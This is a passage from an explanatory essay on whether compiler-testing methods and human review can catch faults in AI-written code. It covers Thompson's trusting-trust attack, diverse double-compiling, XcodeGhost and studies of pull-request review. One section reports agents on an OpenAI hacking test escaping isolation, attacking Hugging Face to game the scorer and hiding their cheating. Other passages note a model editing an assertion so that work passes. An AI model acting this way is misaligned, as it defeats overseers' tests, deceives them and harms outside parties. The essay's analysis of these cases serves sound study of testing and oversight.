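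Tian and colleagues set a broader task of resolving 423 issues from all parts of LLVM, including feature requests. No single combination of model and agent software resolved more than 11%, even when every patch that passed the tests was counted as a success. Most of the failed patches were never tested, because they could not be applied to the source or the compiler no longer built. Different combinations succeeded on different issues, so choosing automatically among twelve patches for each issue raised the rate to 22%. In total, 45% of the issues were solved by at least one of the 36 methods tried.

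These percentages are probably out of date, since neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Tian and colleagues note that on a well-known set of bugs in ordinary applications, the best rate rose from 4.4% in 2023 to nearly 95%. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that the Linux kernel's BPF code, which includes the verifier that Claude examined, had already received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

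LLVM bans patches that an agent submits without human approval, and AI-assisted patches that the contributor has not reviewed and understood (Anderson, 2026, *LLVM project adopts "human in the loop" policy following AI-driven nuisance contributions*). A second person then has to approve the patch, and Zheng and colleagues describe reviewers as so scarce that LLVM settles for one per patch. Producing AI-written repairs faster will therefore help only to the extent that contributors and reviewers can keep up with reading them.

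## Would these methods catch deliberate sabotage?

Every compiler bug described so far was a mistake, including the one that let attackers empty the Curve pools. Someone who sabotages a compiler can find out how people test compilers and choose a fault those tests will miss.

### Choosing a trigger

Random testing finds faults in proportion to how often programs and inputs trigger them. This works well for accidental bugs, because bugs that testers rarely trigger are usually rare for users too. For much the same reason, known miscompilations did little damage to Debian's packages or to programs for zero-knowledge virtual machines.

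Sabotage can do a lot of harm even if its trigger is rare, because the saboteur knows the trigger. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a 64-bit input equals one secret number. The saboteur can enter that number on the first attempt, but a fuzzer that tried a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years, on average, to find it.

In the dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) considers ordinary testing extremely unlikely to expose a sabotaged compiler. Comparing two compilers on random programs does no better, since those programs won't contain the code that triggers the sabotage. A saboteur can also get past tools that scan source code for common mistakes by running them first and changing the code until they report nothing.

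A proof covers every input, including the secret number, so translation validation could in principle catch this kind of sabotage. But the validator is also a compiled program, perhaps built with the same compiler.

### Why clean source proves nothing

The faulty Clang of 2024 damaged the next Clang by accident. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could do this deliberately and make the damage permanent. He first explained the idea with a harmless example.

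C programmers write special characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose the compiler's developers want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The compiler is itself written in C, and the existing version doesn't recognise `\v` yet, so they have to start with the number:

```
first:  if (c == 'v') return 11;
later:  if (c == 'v') return '\v';
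```

They compile the first line and install the result. The new compiler recognises `\v`, so they can switch to the second line and compile again. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but each compiler puts it into the next one it compiles.

Sabotage can persist in the same way. When Thompson's altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it made the result accept an extra password. When it compiled the C compiler, it built both of these behaviours into the new version. Thompson could then delete the code for them from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, and recompiling the programs with the altered compiler would reproduce the sabotage.

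Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. He recalled in 2021 that the altered compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer every time someone rebuilt it. The group noticed the extra bytes and experimented until the sabotage stopped working, but Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was. Wheeler's dissertation reports that nobody detected the sabotage, but Wheeler has since corrected this on a web page, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

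GCC's three-stage build would have caught the extra byte, because the stage 2 and stage 3 compilers would have had different lengths. Without that bug, the two compilers would have been identical, and both would have contained the same sabotage.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's answer is to use a second, unrelated compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

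Let A be the compiler under suspicion, in the form that people actually run, and let s be its source code. Let T be the second compiler, and write c(s, T) for the program that results when T compiles s. In the simplest case, where A was built from s by an earlier copy of itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. The result, B = c(s, T), will contain different instructions from A, because T translates differently. But B should behave as s specifies.
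2. Compile s again, this time with B. Since B follows the rules in s, it should choose exactly the instructions that an honest A would choose.
3. Compare the result with A, byte for byte.

So the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

If A contains an alteration that isn't in s, neither B nor the program B produces will have the alteration, so the comparison will fail. If a different compiler, such as an older version, built A, the first step uses that compiler's source instead of s.

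The two compilers never have to produce the same machine code from the same source, which is a common misunderstanding of the method. The check does depend on several other assumptions:

- T must compile s correctly, and must interpret the language in the way that s requires.
- The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input.
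- T, and the machines used for the check, must not insert the same sabotage as A. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as this doesn't affect the result.
- The copy of A in the comparison must be the one that people run.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that, under assumptions like these, a match means A does what its source specifies. A second proof shows that a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will always match. So a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, possibly but not necessarily because of sabotage.

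| Compiler tested | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | Match, after two corrections to tcc |
| An honest Lisp compiler | GNU CLISP | Match |
| A Lisp compiler sabotaged for research | GNU CLISP | Mismatch |
| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's C compiler | Match, after a long search for differences in the build |

For the sabotaged Lisp compiler, the differences showed code that looked for a login program. No honest compiler needs to do that.

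The mismatch in tcc came from two accidental bugs. The compiler mishandled some conversions to 8-bit numbers, so when it compiled itself it used six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would have worked. It also left two unused bytes unset when it stored certain numbers. Neither bug changed what the resulting compiler did, so ordinary tests could easily have missed both.

GCC was harder to check because the finished compiler contained the name of the directory where Wheeler had built it and because, contrary to its documentation, GCC's build process failed to rebuild one library. Wheeler had first hoped to check the GCC that came with Fedora, but the project had not kept enough information for anyone to recreate it exactly.

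To defeat the check, a saboteur would have to plant the same alteration in every compiler a tester might choose as T. The tester can choose after the attack, use several compilers in turn, or write a private one. An old compiler is also useful, because its developers could hardly have prepared a trigger for a program that didn't exist yet. A verified compiler such as CompCert could also serve as T, even if it is too slow for everyday work.

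A match shows only that the source accurately describes the compiler. If the sabotage is in the source, both sides of the comparison will contain it. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered Microsoft's Visual Studio adding poorly documented calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect this, because the developers had written that behavior into the compiler's source.

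### Rebuilding from a small base

Most people don't compile the programs they install, so they also have to trust whoever did. A reproducible build lets others check that person's work. The developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation, so that anyone with the same source and tools can produce an identical file. If the published file is different, someone may have altered it after the source was written. Wheeler recommends reproducible builds against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where malware inserted a back door while the company was building its product.

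Reproducible builds are also necessary for diverse double-compiling, but they don't replace it, because everyone who uses the same sabotaged compiler will get the same sabotaged file.

Another approach reduces the number of ready-made programs that people have to trust at the start. Developers begin with a very small program that someone can inspect, use it to build a simple compiler, and use that to build a more capable one, until they can compile a whole operating system from source. The operating system GNU Guix does this with GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter. Mes has helped halve the size of the unreadable files the process starts with, and the aim is to start entirely from source.

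Mes has been through a form of diverse double-compiling. Developers built it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files each time. Wheeler says this raises confidence only somewhat, because three of the four checks used GCC and the distributions share many components. Sabotage that had survived in GCC for several versions might have affected all three of those checks.

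### How XcodeGhost came to light

Attacks on developers' tools have also happened outside research. In 2009 the Induc virus altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried the virus. In 2015 XcodeGhost reached many more people.

Xcode is Apple's software for building iPhone apps. The installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and Apple's servers could be slow from China, so some developers there downloaded copies from elsewhere, according to Palo Alto Networks. From March 2015, someone advertised altered copies on Chinese developer forums. These copies added a library to every app built with them. Infected apps sent details of the phone to the attacker's servers and could display messages or open links on command.

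The apps worked normally, their source code was clean, and they passed Apple's review. Antiy's *Analysis and Review of Xcode Unofficial Supply Chain Pollution Incident (XcodeGhost)* (2015) counted 692 infected apps by 20 September, including WeChat, and the security company FireEye later estimated more than 4,000. Reuters' *Apple's App Store suffers first major attack* (2015) called it the first large-scale attack on the store.

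The first clue came from the apps' behaviour. 21CTO's *What Was XcodeGhost?* reports that security staff at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, noticed an app sending encrypted data to a suspicious internet address. Tencent alerted China's national emergency centre for computer networks, which issued a warning in mid-September, about six months after the altered copies first appeared.

Once people suspected Xcode, the evidence was easy to find. The altered copies contained a file that the official version didn't have, and *Detecting XCodeGhost Activity* (Mertens, 2015) showed developers where to look for it. The altered copies also failed a check of their digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed a file since its publisher signed it. Antiy points out that developers could have run this check before using the tools. 9to5Mac reported that Apple removed the infected apps it knew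 about.

Nobody needed diverse double-compiling here, because Apple's genuine version was available for comparison. The attacker also wanted data from the phones, so the apps had to send traffic that others could see. Sabotage that does nothing until it is triggered, like Thompson's extra password, produces no such traffic.

### When the author is a language model

Compilers have no aims of their own, so people could treat their errors as accidents unless someone had tampered with them. This is less clear for language models that write code.

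Treating a model as a careless translator is reasonable. If it misinterprets an instruction or misses a special case, the mistake doesn't depend on how anyone will test the code, so random tests will find it as they find compiler bugs. Wheeler also argues that a self-perpetuating alteration like Thompson's takes clever programming and is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. Assuming sabotage everywhere would create a lot of work, because passing tests would provide little assurance and every program would need a proof or a reader looking for sabotage.

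The reason to allow for purposeful behaviour is what some AI agents have done while being scored. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of breaking into software through a particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

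The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could get it to accept a false solution. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but thought the program would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Some agents also tried to hide evidence of their cheating.

This is evidence of behaviour aimed at a test, not of a wish to cause harm. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents were working on a hacking test, most of the activity came from one unusually persistent internal model, and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. So we can't infer from the incident how often a model would do something similar while writing ordinary software.

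Still, an author that aims to pass the tests is a problem for testers even if it means no harm. Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand. Ten thousand random tests would almost certainly reveal this. But if the author knows those tests and makes the program pass them without fixing the general fault, the program will pass every test and still fail users once in every thousand uses. While repairing LLVM, GPT 5 did a mild version of this when it changed an assertion instead of correcting the error behind it.

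| Author | Tests the author knows | New random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Find common faults | Find common faults |
| Aiming at a passing score | Miss faults | Find common faults |
| Saboteur with a rare trigger | Miss the fault | Miss the fault |

New tests are therefore a good defence against score-seeking, as long as the code's author can't access them. The July agents tried hard to find out about a scorer they couldn't see, so keeping tests secret may require strong security.

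New tests and diverse double-compiling won't help much against sabotage in AI-written source that runs only on a rare trigger. The tests will probably miss the trigger, and the compiler will translate the sabotage faithfully. Someone has to prove that the program is safe or read the source. Reading worked for Borland's Interbase database, to which a developer had added a hidden account with a fixed password around 1994. The account stayed in the product for years, but outside programmers found it within six months after Borland published the source code in July 2000. The founder of Interbase, who had left the company before the account was found, thought that the developer had meant no harm and had only wanted two parts of the database to communicate.

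## Are programmers ceasing to read AI-written code, and losing the ability to?

Outside programmers found the hidden account in Interbase by reading its source code. Catching something similar in AI-written code requires people who still read that code and can understand it. Programmers could stop reading code but keep the skill for years, or never learn it, so a decline in reading and a loss of skill need separate evidence.

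Most of the evidence on whether programmers still read AI-written code comes from pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which other people can comment on before someone merges it into the code. AI agents now open many of them, and the code-sharing site GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on, approved and merged each one.

### What developers and firms say

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 professional developers. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports that they attribute 42% of the code they commit to AI. While 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% always verify it before committing. 38% find it harder to review than code from human colleagues.

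"Always" is a strict standard, so many of the other 52% may verify most of their AI-written code. But "verify" could mean running the tests without reading the code.

Some people say openly that nobody read the code, as Lebar did about the AI-written fuzzer and Paradigm about its Solidus compiler, but both had another way to check the results. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) mentions a broader industry claim that 80% of pull requests get no human comments once a project turns on AI review, and disputes the optimism behind it with data on 3,109 pull requests. People merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. But merge rates don't show how many pull requests people commented on, so the 80% could still be right.

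### What the repositories show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI tools alone had reviewed most of the rest. Its counts imply that a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

This seems alarming until one looks at how the same projects treat code written by people. Duma and colleagues also compared the two kinds within projects that had both. Recalculated as shares of all pull requests, their figures are:

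| Recorded review | Opened by AI agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI tools only | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 30% | 31% |

In these projects, people were about equally likely to review pull requests from agents and from other people. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on those from people. The remaining comments include short ones like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which someone could write without reading the code. But code with no comments may still have been read, because a developer may read an agent's code before opening the pull request.

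More recent data suggest that human review of agents' code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public projects that used agents. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests from people. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for a person's.

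The reviewer is often the person who ran the agent. In the average project over the whole period, merged pull requests divided up as follows:

| Who reviewed it | Opened by AI agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these figures support opposite conclusions. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and about 65% of the agents' pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the agents' share drops to 25%. Neither view quite fits, because people who write code by hand know it from writing it, while a developer who runs an agent may be seeing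 the code for the first time or not looking at it at all.

Projects that skipped human review did so selectively. They merged 25% of the agents' bug fixes without it, but 69% of the pull requests that dealt with tests. A faulty test can't break the product, but people who don't read the code depend on tests to find faults in it.

Even the figures for human review may be too high. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied five projects, including crewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents. On 220 of crewAI's 283 agent pull requests, a maintainer's account had posted a review whose wording identified it as written by AI agents. On 162 of those, the review was the only comment from anyone but the pull request's author. Researchers who identify reviewers by account name could easily count these as human reviews.

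In the same study, code written by people also got merged without a second reader. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, another person approved only 17 of 162 pull requests written by people, yet 152 were merged, most by whoever wrote them.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

A recorded review is weak evidence of how closely someone read the code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of declining care among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Meanwhile, approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell.

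Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more of their code but inspect it as closely as before. However, they measured inspection by counting comments, and even a careful reader comments less on better code. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure whether their code improved. A clearer test would be to plant known faults in agents' pull requests and see whether experienced reviewers miss more of them over time.

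*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approval, of 6.1 percentage points. Other evidence suggests that reviewers still put in effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. People may be looking at more of the agents' pull requests but reading each one less closely, and most of Yu's data come from before review became more common. Some developers in the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected describe giving up on reading individual lines and checking only the results.

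### "Compilers 2.0"

Programmers who check only the results of AI-written code are treating the language model as a compiler. The blog post *LLMs are compilers* made this comparison early on. It says programmers never have to look at compiled code unless they write compilers, and predicts that models will eventually be as reliable as compilers.

In 2026 an OpenAI hardware engineer argued, under the title "Compilers 2.0", that nobody needs to understand a kernel line by line. A kernel here is a small program that does one calculation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers work hard to make kernels fast.

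Kernels suit this argument unusually well because programmers can check a kernel's output against a slow, simple program that does the same calculation, and can time the kernel to see whether it is fast enough to be worth using. Most software has no such reference version.

People already check AI chips by their results. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe testing OpenAI's new chip in the company's lab. They confirmed that language models scored about the same on a set of school maths problems whether they ran on this chip or on Nvidia's. This tests all the chip's software at once without anyone having to read it. But an error that affects few inputs might hardly change the average score. The XLA miscompilation lasted almost two weeks, even though people were using Claude Haiku 3.5 all that time.

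*AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025), which predates the OpenAI engineer's post, objects that nobody can find out why a language model made a mistake. A compiler consists of small passes with defined jobs, so its developers can trace an error to one pass and correct it. Because developers can't do this with a model, there is good reason to expect it to repeat its mistakes. The objection matters less for a kernel that already exists, because an engineer can debug it like any other program.

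Eline makes a different objection in a blog post, and argues that people can rely on the big compilers, despite their bugs, because a whole software community produced each one. A kernel that a model wrote last week for one company has no such community, so there may be nobody else to notice if it goes wrong.

### A trial with a new library

Programmers may lose the ability to judge code if they stop reading it, or if they let a model write it while they are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this. The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Most were junior developers.

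Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them could use an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could produce the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI, that covered debugging, reading code and general concepts.

In two pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

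Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that quiz scores averaged 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap in scores was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because both groups had read a similar amount of code, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The narrower gap in reading code is only partly reassuring for code review, because a reviewer has to notice errors as well as follow what the code does.

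The researchers also watched the recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
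| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who used the AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI, and two of them did better. Those who left the debugging to it learned least and took longest. But the participants chose their own approach, and better programmers may prefer to ask about concepts. The groups were also small, so the results don't show that copying the more successful participants would help anyone else.

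### Other experiments on learning

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial couldn't show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment that retested its 55 participants after 48 hours. The AI users did better on the programming tasks, scoring 89% compared with 69% for the others. They did worse on a quiz about what they had written, and the gap was just as large two days later. Twelve of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the 26 others, though this doesn't show that they were unable to read it.

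Research on whole courses is less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 programming learners. Those who had used AI did slightly better in exams, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from −0.18 to 0.47. The results depended significantly on whether learners could use AI in the exam, as they could in three of the studies. Exams that allow AI measure what a person and a model can do together, so they are weak evidence of whether the person could catch the model's mistakes.

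The way people use AI seems to matter in these experiments too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured guide scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI without the guide gained almost nothing. In the 54-person trial in *AI Cosmos* (2026), participants learned more programming in a structured AI environment than with an ordinary chatbot, but the trial had no group without AI.

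*AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) describes an experiment that dealt more directly with following what code does. Beginners studied AI-written traces, which show step by step what a program does as it runs. The traces helped students at Delft University of Technology, mainly with one kind of loop, but had no overall effect at a second university.

These experiments all study people learning something new, so none tests whether experienced programmers get worse at reading code after years of leaving it to a model. Learning a Python library is also very different from low-level fluency, the ability to read and judge code at the level at which it was generated. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of that ability directly. That would require following working programmers for years and regularly testing whether they can find faults in unfamiliar code without AI.

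Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such a decline could reinforce itself, because reviewers with too much code to check read it less closely, so they learn less from it and become worse at reviewing the next batch. They base this on what developers have written about their work, and present it as a theory to test.

### The few who still read machine code

Nobody seems to have counted the compiler engineers, performance specialists and others who still read machine code for a living, but employers appear to want more of them than they can find. According to a summary of a 2025 talk from AI Engineer, a conference organiser, experts who can speed up kernels are scarce and already have more work than they can handle. They also have to keep up with several programming languages and with chips that differ even within one manufacturer's range. The talk was about having AI write kernels, so the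 speaker had a reason to stress the shortage.

OpenAI itself still looks for such people. A job notice for an engineer to work on kernel performance and AI tools describes the ideal candidate as having "real depth in kernels and accelerators". This suggests that OpenAI isn't ready to do without such expertise, but it doesn't refute the "Compilers 2.0" argument, since a company can leave most kernels unread and still want a few people who could read one.

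People outside these professions can also read machine code when they need to, as Parsa and Cloudflare's engineers did. Tools such as Compiler Explorer, a free website, make this easier. It shows source code beside its assembly and marks which instructions came from which line, so a programmer can examine one function without learning to read a whole program.

A similar group of readers will probably form for AI-written code, because somebody will still have to investigate failures, look for security holes and satisfy the authorities that certify aircraft software. Their task will be easier in some ways than reading machine code, because source code has names and comments, and a model can explain it. In Sonar's survey, 78% of developers had used AI to explain existing code, and 66% of those rated it very or extremely effective. But a reader who relies on such explanations may make the same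 mistakes as the model.

But a small group of readers can do much less for AI-written code than it did for compilers. Millions of people use the same few compilers, so when Cloudflare's engineers traced one bug in Go, the fix protected everyone who upgraded. Fixing a mistake in one AI-written program usually helps only that program's users.

The new specialists would also have to learn differently. Today's readers of machine code learned to read it after learning to program in a higher-level language, whereas future readers of source code might never have written much of it. If Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn to debug by fixing their own errors, employers who want these specialists will have to give junior programmers time to write code by hand, even when a model could do it faster.

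## Do the methods that caught compiler bugs work on AI-written code?

If people stop reading AI-written code, other checks will have to catch its faults. Compiler developers have many such checks, but each depends on something that compilers have and that a new program written by an AI agent for one company may lack.

| What compilers have | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|
| A written definition of correct behaviour | Tests with known answers, proofs, translation validation |
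| Other compilers for the same language, with different mistakes | Differential testing, diverse double-compiling |
| Millions of users | Bug reports |
| The same output every time from the same source | Bisection, GCC's three-stage build |
| No ability to adapt to the tests | Regression suites, fuzzing |

### Knowing what the program should do

The C standard is long and detailed, and people still argue about what it allows. A request to a coding agent may be only a few sentences. Suppose someone asks for an online shop that gives returning customers a discount. The agent has to decide whether a person who cancelled their only previous order counts as a returning customer. Whatever it decides, a tester can't tell from the request whether that decision is wrong.

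*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a prompt now serves as the specification, and that giving it directly to a model removes the stages at which people used to notice gaps. If the prompt leaves out a constraint or an assumption that a human programmer might have asked about, the program may behave in a way that is plausible but wrong.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, sorts the causes of one type of failure into six categories. In one, the model could have asked about a critical requirement but didn't. In another, it knew the requirement but left it out or got it wrong. In a third, the program silently misreads valid input and returns output that looks usable but is wrong, as a miscompiled program might. A tester can check a program against a list of requirements, but can't check for a requirement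 that nobody wrote down. Compiler testers rarely have that problem, because the language standard supplies the requirements.

A model given a written task seems to be wrong less often about the task than about the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents made while working out repairs. It found that 5.5% of their claims about the task were wrong, compared with 13.5% about the existing code and 14.7% about what a fix would do. Most of the wrong claims named real functions and files but misdescribed how they behave. A reader would have to trace the code to notice such a mistake, but a test can expose it by running the code. These results are fairly encouraging for testing, provided the task is clear enough to test against.

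### Working out the rules from the code

Where nobody has written a specification, a model can try to infer one. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that does this for Python libraries. The agent reads a function's name, documentation and surrounding code, and proposes a property that should hold for every valid input. A property-based testing tool called Hypothesis then generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the property.

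For example, one library has a function that splits a dictionary, a table of names and values, into smaller pieces. Joining the pieces should give back the original:

```
join(split(d)) = d
```

It didn't, because the function kept returning the first piece. Nobody had to give the agent the right output for any particular dictionary. In the numerical library NumPy, the agent noticed that a function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, although the distribution has only positive ones. The agent's fix was wrong. The researchers traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation and rewrote the formula.

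The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 packages. The researchers checked 50 of them and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% were both real and worth reporting. They then had the model score every report, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. A person who checks only those will waste much less time on false reports, but will miss any real bugs that scored lower.

One rejected report shows a limit of the method. The agent reported a bug in a date library because its Easter function returned a date that wasn't a Sunday for some years under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that only the maintainers can settle a question like that.

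People had written and documented most of these libraries over many years. With AI-written code, the same model may write the program, its comments and its tests, and put the same wrong assumption in all three. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) warns that test oracles written by language models tend to describe what the code does, not what it should do. It therefore requires every finding to be checked and demonstrated by a program run. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) takes the properties it tests from a specification instead of the code. This avoids copying the code's mistakes, but somebody has to write the specification.

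### A C compiler built with GCC as the reference

In early 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents a task that already had good checks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust in two weeks, without internet access. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 in model fees.

Each agent repeatedly chose a problem, claimed it by writing a small text file so that no other agent would take it, and fixed it. At first the problems were mostly failing programs from compiler test suites. Carlini spent more effort on the tests and other feedback than on anything else, because an agent will work towards whatever the tests measure. If the tests aren't "nearly perfect", it will solve the wrong problem.

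This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge program that either runs or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. Run the resulting kernel. If it works, the fault isn't in the selected files.
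3. If it fails, switch some of the selected files back to GCC and try again, to narrow down where the fault is.

Each agent could now work on different files. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, so the agents also had to search for faulty combinations. The agents could assume that the files compiled by GCC were correct, so a failure had to come from the files compiled by the other compiler. This method differs from differential testing because nobody compared the two compilers' output.

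The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including GCC's torture tests, and could build Linux for three kinds of processor. It still relied on GCC for one piece of PC start-up code, which must fit in 32 kilobytes, because its own version took more than 60. Even with every optimisation turned on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

### What outside testers found

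Lattner, the founder of LLVM, reviewed the C compiler that AI agents wrote and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project (*The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). Lattner thought several design choices suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than handle C in general, and expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite.

The random program generators Csmith and YARPGen soon provided such programs. The compiler had a 99% pass rate on most test suites, but in results on the project's GitHub page it silently miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs, about one in seven, and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. In Regehr's 2013 comparison, even the GCC of the 1990s silently miscompiled only about one random program in 420, though it crashed on many more.

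Regehr (2026) wanted to know how deep the trouble went, and ran YARPGen on the compiler repeatedly. One of the failing programs contained this calculation:

```
unsigned a = 3357492005;
b = a / (long)3;
```

The right answer is 1,119,164,001. The number in `a` is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and several of the compiler's bugs came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers.

Regehr shrank each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the compiler, with GCC and LLVM available as references. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more miscompilations, and a similar run with Csmith also found none. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr accidentally gave it a program with undefined behaviour, but this was easy to notice.

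Lattner was therefore right that the compiler failed outside its tests, but eleven fixes were enough to repair it for the parts of C that the two fuzzers generate. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had fitted the whole design so closely to their tests that nobody could repair it. He is sure that more bugs remain in other parts of C. The new compiler also does little optimisation, which is where fuzzers find most bugs in GCC and LLVM.

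Nobody had to read the compiler's code to get this far. Regehr can't say whether Codex's fixes are good beyond appearing to work, and wrote: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." But few AI-written programs can be tested against a language standard and two excellent reference programs, using fuzzers that researchers have been improving for 15 years.

### Porting a program that already works

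A port, which is a translation of an existing program into another programming language, has some of the same advantages, because the original shows what the new version should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest well-documented example. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In May 2026, Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices.

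Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

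```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

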